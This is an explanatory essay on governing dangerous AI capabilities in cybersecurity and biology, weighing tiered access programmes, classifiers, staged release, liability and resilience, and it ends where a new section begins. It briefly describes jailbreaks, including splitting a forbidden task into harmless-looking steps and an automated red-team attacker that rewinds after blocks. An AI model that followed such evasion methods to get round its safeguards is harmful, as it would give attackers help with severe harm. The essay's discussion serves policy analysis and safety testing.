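# Governing high-risk AI capabilities: the case for it, and whether access restrictions work

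## What are high-risk AI capabilities, and how is access to them restricted?

A high-risk AI capability is something an AI model can do that could materially help a person cause severe harm. The restrictions that leading AI companies had in force in late 2026 addressed two such capabilities: finding and exploiting software flaws, and assisting with biology relevant to dangerous pathogens. An access restriction is any rule or technical measure that limits who can use a model or capability, or on what terms. Restrictions range in strictness from a filter that blocks certain topics for everyone to individual access approval, where a company must check and approve each person or organisation before they can use the model at all.

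A software attack often starts with a vulnerability, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended. The attacker then uses an exploit, code that takes advantage of the mistake. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it warned that models of this class excel at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. They can also carry out other parts of an attack, such as scouting a target and moving between machines inside its network.

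Anthropic's biological example involved adeno-associated viruses, which are used to deliver gene therapies. The company tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The models outperformed specialised protein models without explicit training for the task. Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result falls well short of designing a pathogen, but Anthropic took it as a warning that the same skill could one day help someone design one. Skills like this are dual-use, meaning they serve both protective and harmful ends, often through the same request.

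### The same request, two purposes

The maintainer of a web server might ask a model to "find the vulnerabilities in this code" before patching the program. A thief might send the same request with the same file, copied from a public repository, in order to break into a hospital that runs the server. The correct answer is the same for both, and the text the model receives doesn't establish who they are, whose systems they are allowed to access, or what they will do next. Either could claim a good purpose. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave nearly the same example in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and conceded that restrictions had "historically created friction for good-faith work" because of this ambiguity.

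The thief's break-in would be misuse, meaning harm that a person causes on purpose with a model's help. The term doesn't cover accidents or cases where a model does damage that its user never wanted. Checking who the user is would do little to prevent either.

### Filters, jailbreaks and tiers

Developers train their models to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as a request to steal credentials. They also run safeguard classifiers, smaller automated systems that detect and block risky requests or answers. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. The classifiers also caught apparent attempts at distillation, which means harvesting a model's answers to train a rival. Anthropic found that, on average, fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the classifiers. But the company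 chose to divert most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, so a working biologist would have been diverted far more often than an accountant.

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. For example, a user might break a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with an automated attacker that had 400 turns to get help with a short offensive task, sometimes as simple as encrypting files on a remote server. The attacker could rewind or start again whenever a safeguard blocked it. Anthropic thinks ruling out every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

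A company can also loosen the filter for only some users through access tiers, which determine the requests a model will answer for each user. Under Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, users without approval get standard safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, while users in the Daybreak Blue tier get fewer refusals from the same model. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, only organisations in the higher Daybreak Red tier get fewer refusals.

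### Four meanings of access

Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, called the division of models into open and closed, which is common in public debate, a false dichotomy. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, counted seven. Both scales mainly track how much of a model the developer hands over. Two customers who query the same hosted model can be at the same level on either scale, although by 2026 one may get answers that the other does not. Distinguishing four meanings of "access" helps in understanding the current programmes.

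The simplest form of access is asking a hosted model questions. The model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents. The user exchanges text with it through a website or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send the text. The user has no direct access to the model itself and is subject to all of its safeguards.

Other users may get access to the same hosted model with fewer safeguards, as Daybreak Blue members do. They don't download the model, but the developer blocks fewer of their requests. Some requests are still prohibited. For example, Anthropic prohibits extortion and the mass destruction of data at every tier of its *Cyber Verification Program* for vetted security workers.

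Deploying a model commercially, by building it into a service for other people, gives some of its power to customers whom the developer has never checked. Approval for Anthropic's programme therefore covers only an applicant's own security work, and serving clients requires a second application. A firm can apply if its staff run the model and give clients only results that the staff have reviewed, but not yet if it wants customers to enter prompts themselves. OpenAI likewise forbids Daybreak members to resell their access or build it into products for outside users.

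Anyone who has a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, can run the model on their own hardware, alter it and try to train away its refusals. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights. OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 is an early example.

A developer can revoke anything that depends on it continuing to run the model, including ordinary queries, relaxed safeguards and commercial deployment. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a member's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI plans to remove one of its specialised models, GPT-5.5-Cyber, from its API on 1 February 2027. In June 2026 Anthropic temporarily suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the US government placed export controls on them. The researcher Toby Shevlane named this kind of arrangement structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered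 AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes as an interface through which the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke permission. Revoking access stops future requests, but it cannot recall an exploit that the user has already saved.

A developer cannot revoke access to a model's weights once people have downloaded them. In February 2023, Meta announced that it would grant researchers access to its LLaMA model case by case. According to Brammer, the weights leaked online one week after Meta began taking requests. People Meta had turned down could then download the same file as those it had approved.

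### From GPT-2 to vetted users

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 set the pattern for later debates about restricted release. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company announced that it would withhold the full 1.5-billion-parameter model and publish a much smaller one. It feared that people would use the full model to generate misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, and aimed only to limit how many organisations did so at first and to gain time for discussion. It released larger versions in May and August, an approach it called staged release, while university partners studied the unreleased full model.

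By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who recreated the model, argued in an MIT Technology Review article that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which included OpenAI, called the staged release "a useful experiment" because of the debate it had provoked.

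OpenAI published the full weights nine months after the first announcement. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremist groups could adapt the model to produce propaganda, but the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This doesn't show whether the staged release prevented misuse, because would-be propagandists may have lacked the best version or may have found text of that quality not worth the trouble. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such systems grew more reliable and coherent.

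When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights and sold access through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the revenue would pay for research, few firms could run so large a model themselves, and a hosted model let it respond to misuse, whereas with an open release "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". Staff reviewed each proposed application before it went live, asking how open-ended it was and who its end users would be. OpenAI was therefore approving commercial deployments individually six years before the present programmes. The arrangement served both safety and the company's commercial interest, and the two have been hard to tell apart ever since. The news outlet Axios made the same observation about the 2026 programmes in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, writing that selective access keeps hacking skills with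 defenders and gives the companies a way to sell their strongest models.

In 2026 companies began vetting users for access to particular skills within a model, above all hacking. OpenAI opened a pilot programme in February for security professionals who wanted fewer refusals. In April Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model too dangerous to release widely. OpenAI offered broader access through several tiers, with stricter identity checks for each step up, as Axios reported in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The companies' methods have become more alike since October, when Anthropic introduced three tiers of its own. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest.

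### One model, two versions

As of early December 2026, Anthropic sells its most capable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer of these safeguards, to vetted organisations. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as "the same underlying model", and Anthropic charges the same price for both.

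On most work, a customer would notice little difference between the public and vetted versions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the public version scored 74.6% on a test of scientific tasks and the vetted version scored 75.3%. The company attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. For cybersecurity, it lists only the vetted version's results, including 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws.

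The public version therefore still has the hazardous skill, and public safety depends on the classifiers continuing to block access to it. In Anthropic's cyber evaluations of the earlier Fable 5, the classifiers kept the model from making any progress, but nobody in those evaluations was trying to evade them. The safety of the vetted version depends much more on choosing the right customers and monitoring what they do.

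OpenAI's arrangement is more mixed, because Daybreak relaxes the safeguards on some general models and also offers models with extra training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, introduced in August, builds on the general model GPT-5.6 Sol. Further training made it better at finding flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, better at chaining exploits together, and less likely to refuse. Jailbreaking the general model would not by itself supply what that training added. OpenAI released the newest model in the line, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, on 5 November. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that only a small number of approved customers would have it at first, and even organisations in Daybreak Red need separate approval.

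### Two separate questions

Disputes about these programmes tend to conflate two questions. The first is whether a capability should be governed at all, which depends on how severe the harm could be, how much a model adds to what people could already do without it, and what defenders and scientists would lose. The second is whether a given restriction lowers the risk, which depends on whom it stops, whether they can jailbreak the guarded version, and whether another model would serve them equally well.

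Someone can support governing a high-risk capability and still doubt that restricting access is the right way to do it. A person may want exploit development controlled but think that vetting one company's customers achieves little if attackers can download a comparable open-weight model. A critic of the decision to withhold GPT-2's weights could grant that automated propaganda is a real danger and object only that withholding them did nothing to reduce it. A government worried about AI assistance with pathogens might leave access to the models alone and act at a later step, by requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

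## Why govern dangerous AI capabilities at all?

Restricting access is one way to govern a high-risk capability. A legislature could also make developers pay for damage that people do with their models, or require tests before release. The first argument for any of these measures is that misuse can harm people other than the developer. When a thief uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear the losses, while the developer keeps the thief's subscription fee. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A company will usually spend too little on preventing such a cost unless the law makes it pay.

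### When punishment comes too late

The law normally responds to harm after it happens. Courts order wrongdoers to pay damages or send them to prison, and the prospect of this deters others. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compared this approach with safety rules that apply before an accident. He argued that the choice depends on whether the regulator or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay in full for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

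The threat of damages or prison protects others from AI misuse only if a would-be wrongdoer expects to be caught and stands to lose something comparable to the harm. The people behind the worst misuse may be untraceable, far too poor to pay for the damage, or indifferent to punishment. The threat will not stop such people, so protecting others from them requires acting early, before the harm occurs.

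If a criminal who owns $50,000 does $10 million of damage, a court can recover at most 0.5% of the loss. If victims identify and sue such criminals only one time in ten, the expected payment is at most 0.05% of the harm, which is hardly a deterrent.

Shavell was writing about accidents, though, and misuse is deliberate. Prison can deter people who couldn't pay damages, and breaking into a computer network can bring a sentence of up to ten years in the United States. But the threat of prison does little to deter an attacker who operates from a country that won't extradite him, or one who doesn't expect to survive. Shavell's reasoning fits developers better, because they don't want the harm, can make it less likely by taking care, and will take more care if they expect to pay for it. A large AI company could compensate a hospital for a week of cancelled operations, but no company could compensate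 the world for a pandemic. Once the damages would bankrupt a company, a larger potential harm doesn't increase its incentive to take care.

Critics of advance controls reply that existing law already punishes the harmful act. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), published by the think tank Center for Data Innovation, points out that American law deals with defamation, fraud and incitement after publication and doesn't require speakers to get permission first. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, accept that this is the usual pattern, since police mostly investigate crimes already committed. But they list exceptions. Treaties ban the possession of chemical and biological weapons, and many governments control the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as their use. In these cases, punishing someone afterwards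 would do little to make up for the harm.

Shavell's point about knowledge favours the critics. A developer usually understands its model better than a regulator does, so a rule written in advance may demand the wrong precautions. Liability can also work when the thief has few assets, if a company that could have prevented the crime has to cover the losses. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of American credit cards. Cardholders can challenge unauthorised charges above $50, which gives financial institutions a reason to invest in security. A similar rule might work for AI-assisted fraud, where losses are frequent and each is small enough for a company to cover. The argument for acting before the harm is therefore much stronger for pandemics and attacks on power grids than for most of the crime that AI will assist.

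### Harms and releases that cannot be undone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." Published model weights are a clear example. Anderljung and Hazell note in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that a developer cannot reverse an open release, even if severe harm follows. A developer that has been too cautious can usually loosen its restrictions soon afterwards.

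This difference makes waiting valuable if evidence about the danger will arrive in the meantime and the delay sacrifices little. Suppose that releasing a model brings 10 units of benefit if it is safe and 50 units of harm if it is dangerous, and that the developer puts the chance of danger at 10%. Releasing it today has a positive expected value, 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Now suppose that six months of testing would show whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would lose 1 unit of benefit. The developer would then release the model only if it proved safe, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. A developer who thinks the model is probably safe should still wait, as long as the delay loses less than 5 units, the expected harm that testing avoids.

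The result depends on three assumptions, any of which may be wrong. First, testing may not resolve the uncertainty. OpenAI spent nine months releasing GPT-2 in stages and found no strong evidence of misuse, which left open whether the caution had been necessary. Second, another developer may publish an equally capable model during the wait, so that the first developer gives up six months of benefits without preventing any harm. Third, delay may do permanent harm. If a restriction delays a gene therapy by six months, some patients will die before it arrives.

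Misuse also varies in how permanent its harm is. A hospital with good backups can restore files that an attacker has encrypted and patch the flaw that let the attacker in, but it cannot undo the theft of medical records. An engineered virus that spreads between people would be worse than either, because each infection can lead to more. Concern about irreversibility therefore gives the most support to caution about publishing model weights and about biological capabilities. It gives the least support to restrictions on ordinary queries to a hosted model, because the developer can tighten those restrictions as soon as it sees trouble, although a single answer containing a working exploit can be enough to cause lasting harm.

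### The least cautious decides

In 1859 a wealthy Australian grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits for hunting, expecting them to do little harm. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other landowners could have imported rabbits, and only one had to do so for the damage to occur. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the episode to illustrate a problem that arises even among people with good intentions.

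Suppose several developers can each release the same model. All of them want to release it only if that would benefit the world, but each judges this independently and imperfectly. The model gets released if even one developer thinks it should, so the decision rests with whoever has the most favourable estimate, and the most favourable of many estimates is likely to be too favourable. Developers acting alone will therefore release harmful models too often, so they need some way of deciding together.

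Bostrom and colleagues put this into a formula. Call the true value of the release *V*, which is negative if the release would do harm. Each developer's estimate is *V* plus a random error, and *F* is the function that gives the probability of an error falling below any given size. One developer will then mistake a harmful release for a good one with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). With *N* developers, the probability that at least one makes this mistake is

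1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Let *V* be −1 and let the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer then wrongly releases the model 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer releases it is about 50% with four developers, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty, even though none of them has become more reckless.

A developer who understands this can correct for it by requiring a larger apparent benefit before acting. In one version of the model, where good and bad initiatives are equally likely, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a lone decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero. If there are two decision-makers, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations, and if there are four, above 1. They also describe collective remedies, such as a majority vote or deference to an institution with authority over the question. American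 microbiologists adopted a collective remedy in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

The model assumes that developers make independent errors, but AI companies read the same research and often run similar tests, so their mistakes probably overlap. If they all made exactly the same error, twenty developers would be no more likely than one to release the AI system, and the risk would stay at 16%. The model also assumes that everyone acts for the common good, whereas revenue and prestige give companies further reasons to release. I expect overlapping errors to make the real risk lower than the model predicts and these added incentives to make it higher, with no obvious way to tell which effect is larger.

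National law solves only part of the problem. As Bostrom and colleagues recognise, if every country made its own developers defer to a regulator, the most permissive country would decide for the world. The formula also applies in reverse, when any one of several people can block a project. If a good vaccine project, worth +1 on the same scale, needs the consent of five independent reviewers, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is 58%. Adding vetoes to make a system safer can therefore leave it as biased as a system with none.

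One historical objection is that progress has often come from people who ignored the consensus. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successful mavericks better than the harmful ones. They add that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that a bias towards acting alone did some good by offsetting that hostility. This is a fair reply about the past, but anyone who applies the argument to AI still has to show that the industry now leans towards releasing too much.

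### One malicious user among many

A harmful release can happen if just one developer is too optimistic about the risks, and a catastrophe may need only one person who wants to cause it. Suppose that one person in a million would use a certain weapon if they could make it. If only a thousand experts have the skill, the chance that any of them would use it is about 0.1%. If a model gives the skill to ten million people, the expected number who would use it is ten, even though the share of people willing to do so is the same.

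Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is an extreme version of this argument. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A ban on the research would then have failed, because students could have worked out the method themselves, and confiscating all the glass would have been nearly impossible. Humanity avoided this because real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

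Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

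The hypothesis supports governing AI only with the further premise that some AI model will supply the black ball or put it within reach of many more people. Bostrom doesn't argue for that premise when he sets out the hypothesis. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Whether current models bring mass-casualty weapons within reach depends on marginal risk, the danger the models add to what people could already do.

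The hypothesis can also be used to justify extreme measures. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive technologies that would by default destroy civilization would require constant, real-time surveillance of everyone in the world. Many people would regard that as a disaster too. His narrower proposals are easier to accept. For biology, he suggests two measures that don't involve AI models: background checks in some laboratories, and having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people own the machines that make it.

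### When attack improves before defence

Many dangerous AI capabilities are dual-use. Making a model widely available would give it to defenders as well as criminals, so it isn't obvious that criminals would benefit on balance.

If attackers and defenders receive a more capable model on the same day, attackers may benefit first, even if defenders end up better off. An attacker can use a new software flaw on the day they find it, while a defender has to find it, write a patch, check that the patch doesn't break anything, and install it on every affected machine. Giving defenders the model first would reduce the damage. Suppose hospitals need 90 days to fix the flaws a new model can find. Public release on day one leaves them exposed for up to 90 days, whereas a 60-day head start cuts this to at most 30. The head start doesn't help if the hospitals aren't given the model or don't have the staff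 to use it.

The best-known case against this worry comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that automated tools for finding flaws have tended to favour defenders, who can search their own systems and repair them before anyone attacks. Google, for example, has added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed programs unusual input to see what makes them fail. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they add that fuzzers, which anyone could download, had outperformed unaided people for years and had become core tools of defence.

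That history is evidence of how things ended up, but the argument for a head start concerns the period before that, which Kapoor and Narayanan describe as painful. When computer worms first spread across the internet, they did billions of dollars of damage, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI could upset the balance again, and they name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. They also concede that attackers aren't held back by the slow pace at which organisations adopt new technology.

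Anderljung and Hazell are more hopeful about software in the long run. If programmers can eventually write code without vulnerabilities, better tools will help defenders more and more, until attackers have nothing left to exploit. Biology has no equivalent, because nobody can quickly patch the human immune system. A vaccine takes time to develop, test, manufacture and distribute, while a pathogen copies itself. The case for protecting defenders' lead is therefore temporary in software but could last much longer in biology.

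### Resilience instead of restriction

Someone could accept every argument so far and still prefer to build resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than control who has dangerous capabilities. Advocates of resilience contrast it with nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy for limiting how many actors have a technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model can lack the information needed to recognise misuse. To write a phishing email, a message that tricks someone into giving up a password, an attacker may ask for a summary of a target's public profile and then for help writing a persuasive letter. A salesman could make either request. The malice lies in how the attacker combines the answers, which happens outside the model. They conclude that the main defences also belong outside the model, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training,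 which work against emails that people write themselves too. For biological weapons, they would act where someone tries to buy the materials.

They also argue that nonproliferation is brittle, because one leaked set of weights or one cheaper training method can defeat it, and society will have built no other protection. They add that it has to grow harsher as the technology spreads, since governments would need to control a few data centres at first and eventually much ordinary computing, which would concentrate power in whoever held that control.

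*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, explains why the technology spreads. Building the best model keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A policy aimed at the frontier can concentrate on a few very large computing clusters, but one aimed at stopping novices from engineering smallpox has to block a fixed skill forever, while the equipment needed for it shrinks. Toner notes that a task can go from needing a world-class cluster to running on a gaming chip in a couple of years. She compares this to nuclear bombs needing less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

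Yet Toner supports short, targeted delays that lengthen what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between an AI capability's first appearance and its wide availability. During this time, society knows what is coming and can prepare, for example by training power grid operators, building better cyber defences, screening DNA orders, or stockpiling protective equipment. She admits that the buffer may turn out too short if AI advances very quickly or the necessary repairs prove very difficult.

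By 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the most capable models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. They take this as a reason to invest in resilience, but the short gap is a problem for both access restrictions and resilience, because defenders have to prepare in the same few months. A water company that needs two years to replace its control system gains little from a four-month delay, and no more from a resilience policy that begins when the model comes out. Kapoor and Narayanan also describe the American federal government as poor at the kind of coordinated work that resilience requires. They recommend improving the government, which is sensible long-term advice but offers little protection over the next year.

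*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes the picture of gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology*, including the claim that advanced AI will be slow to spread through the economy. This dispute has limited bearing on misuse, because Kapoor and Narayanan base their view of misuse on the balance between attack and defence and already accept that criminals can adopt AI quickly. Faster progress would still weaken their case by leaving less time to build defences.

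Supporters and critics of access restrictions disagree less in practice than their slogans suggest. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) treat adaptation as a complement to controls on the technology, which they expect to become less feasible as more developers appear. Toner would accept a delay if society used the time to adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that restricting access "might be helpful in the short run". Their objection is strongest against permanent restrictions and against governments that restrict access but neglect other measures. Castro goes further and opposes any requirement for government approval because, he argues, foreign and open-weight models would remain available and insecure systems would stay insecure. He would instead fund government testing of models and fix the insecure systems.

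### Weighing misuse against use

Anderljung and Hazell weigh these considerations using what they call the misuse-use trade-off. They divide misuse into stages: someone acquires a capability, uses it to cause harm, and then faces any response. Restricting a capability acts at the first stage. They generally prefer later measures, because a spam filter or a court can respond to what a person did. They would restrict a capability when the potential harm is large, later measures are not enough, and the restriction can target misuse without blocking much else.

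Their test can be written as an inequality. Restricting a capability makes sense when

*P* − *L* > max(0, *P*′ − *L*′)

Here *P* is the harm the restriction prevents and *L* is the legitimate value it destroys. *P*′ and *L*′ are the same quantities for the best later measure, such as faster patching. The restriction has to do better than both the later measure and doing nothing, which the zero represents.

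The first two quantities break down further:

*P* = *M* × *H* × *t* × *e*

*L* = *U* × *V* × *f* × *g*

- *M* is the number of attempted misuses, and *H* is the average harm from each.
- *t* is the share of misuses that the restriction catches, and *e* is the share of their harm that it then prevents. If a blocked attacker simply uses another model, *e* is close to zero.
- *U* is the number of legitimate uses, and *V* is the average value of each.
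- *f* is the share of legitimate uses that the restriction wrongly catches, and *g* is the share of their value that is lost as a result.

Anderljung and Hazell present the same terms as a ratio, *P* divided by *L*. Both harm and value include effects on other people. For instance, if academics lose access to a model, the public also loses their scrutiny of it. Preventing misuse can also benefit honest users. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in stopping it, and email would be worth much less.

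Some invented figures show how much a filter's benefit depends on whether blocked attackers have alternatives. In this example, a model receives a million legitimate security requests worth $10 each and 100 malicious ones that would each do $100,000 of harm, so the total value and the total harm are both $10 million. A filter blocks 80% of the malicious requests and 5% of the legitimate ones, and half of the blocked users in each group find another way to get what they want. The filter therefore prevents $4 million of harm and destroys $250,000 of value. If a comparable open-weight model then appears and 98% of blocked attackers switch to it, the filter prevents only $160,000 of harm, which is less than the value it destroys, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

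Later measures also change the calculation. In the first version, before the open-weight model, if faster patching would prevent $6 million of the harm at a cost of $1 million in interrupted service, its net benefit would be $5 million. That is more than the filter's $3.75 million, so the filter fails on a strict reading of the inequality. But a government can do both. Patching would leave $4 million of harm, and the filter would still prevent $1.6 million of that for $250,000. When two measures can work together, it is better to count in *P* only the harm that the later measure would leave.

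Drug discovery shows how hard the terms are to estimate. In 2021 two researchers changed MegaSyn, a program that designs drug molecules, to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000 toxins and predicted that some would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell think such programs should run behind an interface that blocks highly toxic results, with an approval process for researchers who need those results. The potential harm is great, and there is little anyone can do once a chemical attack has begun. But the two researchers had used public data and software, so a determined person could rebuild the program. Anderljung and Hazell therefore expect checks on companies that synthesise chemicals to matter more than restrictions on the software.

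The trade-off also helps assess the objection that nobody should restrict a general-purpose tool because of what a few users do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to make a model that cannot be misused to trying to build a computer that cannot do bad things. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of another general-purpose tool, encryption software, because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Officials had badly underestimated *U* × *V* in the inequality.

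The objection works well against restricting a whole general-purpose model, which has an enormous number of legitimate uses, but less well against restricting one of the model's skills. Many commercial drones warn their pilots and hover at the edge of a prohibited area, but they can still fly elsewhere. Similarly, a filter that blocks help with building extortion software doesn't affect accountants or novelists who use the same model. Finding software flaws is harder to isolate, because the people with the most legitimate need for that skill work on the same problems as attackers.

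Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, because there is no class of similar past events to count and no exact model to calculate from, and that forecasters' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that help under many assumptions and would avoid limits on freedom that people could reasonably reject. Their argument is a good reason not to trust a precise value for *P*, but policymakers still have to choose, and leaving a capability unrestricted also depends on a judgement about how much harm will follow. The inequality is most useful for finding out what two people disagree about. If they disagree about whether attackers have good substitutes, for example, they are disagreeing about *e*, and evidence could settle that.

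### From governing a capability to restricting access

Together these arguments make a good case for some governance of capabilities that could cause mass death or disable essential services. Governments cannot rely on punishment to deal with harm on that scale, a mistake may be permanent, and the most careless developer or user can harm everyone else. The case is weaker for capabilities that mainly make ordinary crime easier, because courts, insurers and better security can do more to limit the harm.

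Each of these arguments could also support remedies other than access restrictions. If the problem is that a developer could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe, the government could require it to carry insurance or meet safety standards. Joint decisions about publishing weights would address the unilateralist's curse and could leave access to hosted models unchanged. Defenders who are slower than attackers might benefit more from money and staff than from limits on who else can use the model.

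Badly designed controls could miss the danger they were meant to address. According to a 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, some government review of AI models is probably necessary, but it is doubtful that an arbitrary process with unclear standards would make anyone safer. Another problem, according to the analysis, is that a process focused on deployment would overlook serious risks from models that companies use internally. An access restriction is justified only if it prevents harm that would otherwise have happened, and how much it can prevent depends on how much danger access adds.

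## How much danger does access to a model add?

If a model tells a would-be attacker only what is already on Wikipedia, taking the model away makes nobody safer. A restriction can remove only the marginal risk, what the model adds to search engines, textbooks, ordinary software and other models. Uplift is the same idea applied to one person: the increase in their chance of completing a harmful task when they have the model. A simple formula connects the two:

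marginal risk = *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*

Here *N* is the number of people who attempt the harm, *p*₀ is their chance of success without the model, *p*₁ is their chance with it, and *H* is the average harm from a success. If a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 1.4% for each of a hundred novices, and from 50% to 60% for each of five expert teams, it adds on average 0.4 successful attacks by novices and 0.5 by teams, even though the novices' chance grows by 40% and the teams' by only 20%. A claim that a model makes success "1.4 times as likely" therefore means little without the starting rate. A model could also increase *N* by encouraging more people to try, or *H* by making each success more damaging.

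### Six steps towards an estimate

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating the added danger. They wrote about open-weight models, but the method suits any form of access. The first step is to identify the threat: the harm, the means, and the people who might cause it, since a lone hacker and an intelligence service have very different resources. "Cyber risk" is too vague, because finding flaws in software and writing malware are separate threats, and a model might add a lot to one and little to the other.

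The analyst then describes the risk and the defences that exist without the model. Kapoor and colleagues used automated tools for finding software flaws as an example. Attackers had used such tools for years, including fuzzers and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing a system's security. They also needed only one flaw, while defenders had to deal with all of them. Defenders ran the same tools, layered their protections so that one flaw wouldn't expose everything, and paid outsiders to report bugs.

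The next step is to examine the evidence of marginal risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with open-weight models. They then considered how easily defenders could respond to any new risk, and counted AI-assisted fuzzing as an advantage for defenders. The final step is to state the assumptions. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. On those assumptions they judged the marginal risk to be low.

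The same steps led to the opposite conclusion for fake sexual images of real people. Open-weight image models let people with no editing skill produce fakes of specific individuals, victims had already suffered harm, and few defences looked workable. Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. None of the six was enough on its own to show that open models had made society less safe, though that doesn't make them wrong.

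Estimates of the added danger depend heavily on what the analyst compares the model with. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, including the world as it is and a more restricted release of the same model. A developer who compares each new model only with the last one on the market may find a small difference every time. If ten releases in a row each raised an attacker's chance of success by a tenth, no single comparison would look alarming, but the chance would have grown to 2.6 times its original level. A fixed baseline, such as the internet without any AI model, reveals this gradual increase. Comparing a model with its rivals is still the right way to decide whether restricting that particular model would achieve anything.

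### Novices in a laboratory

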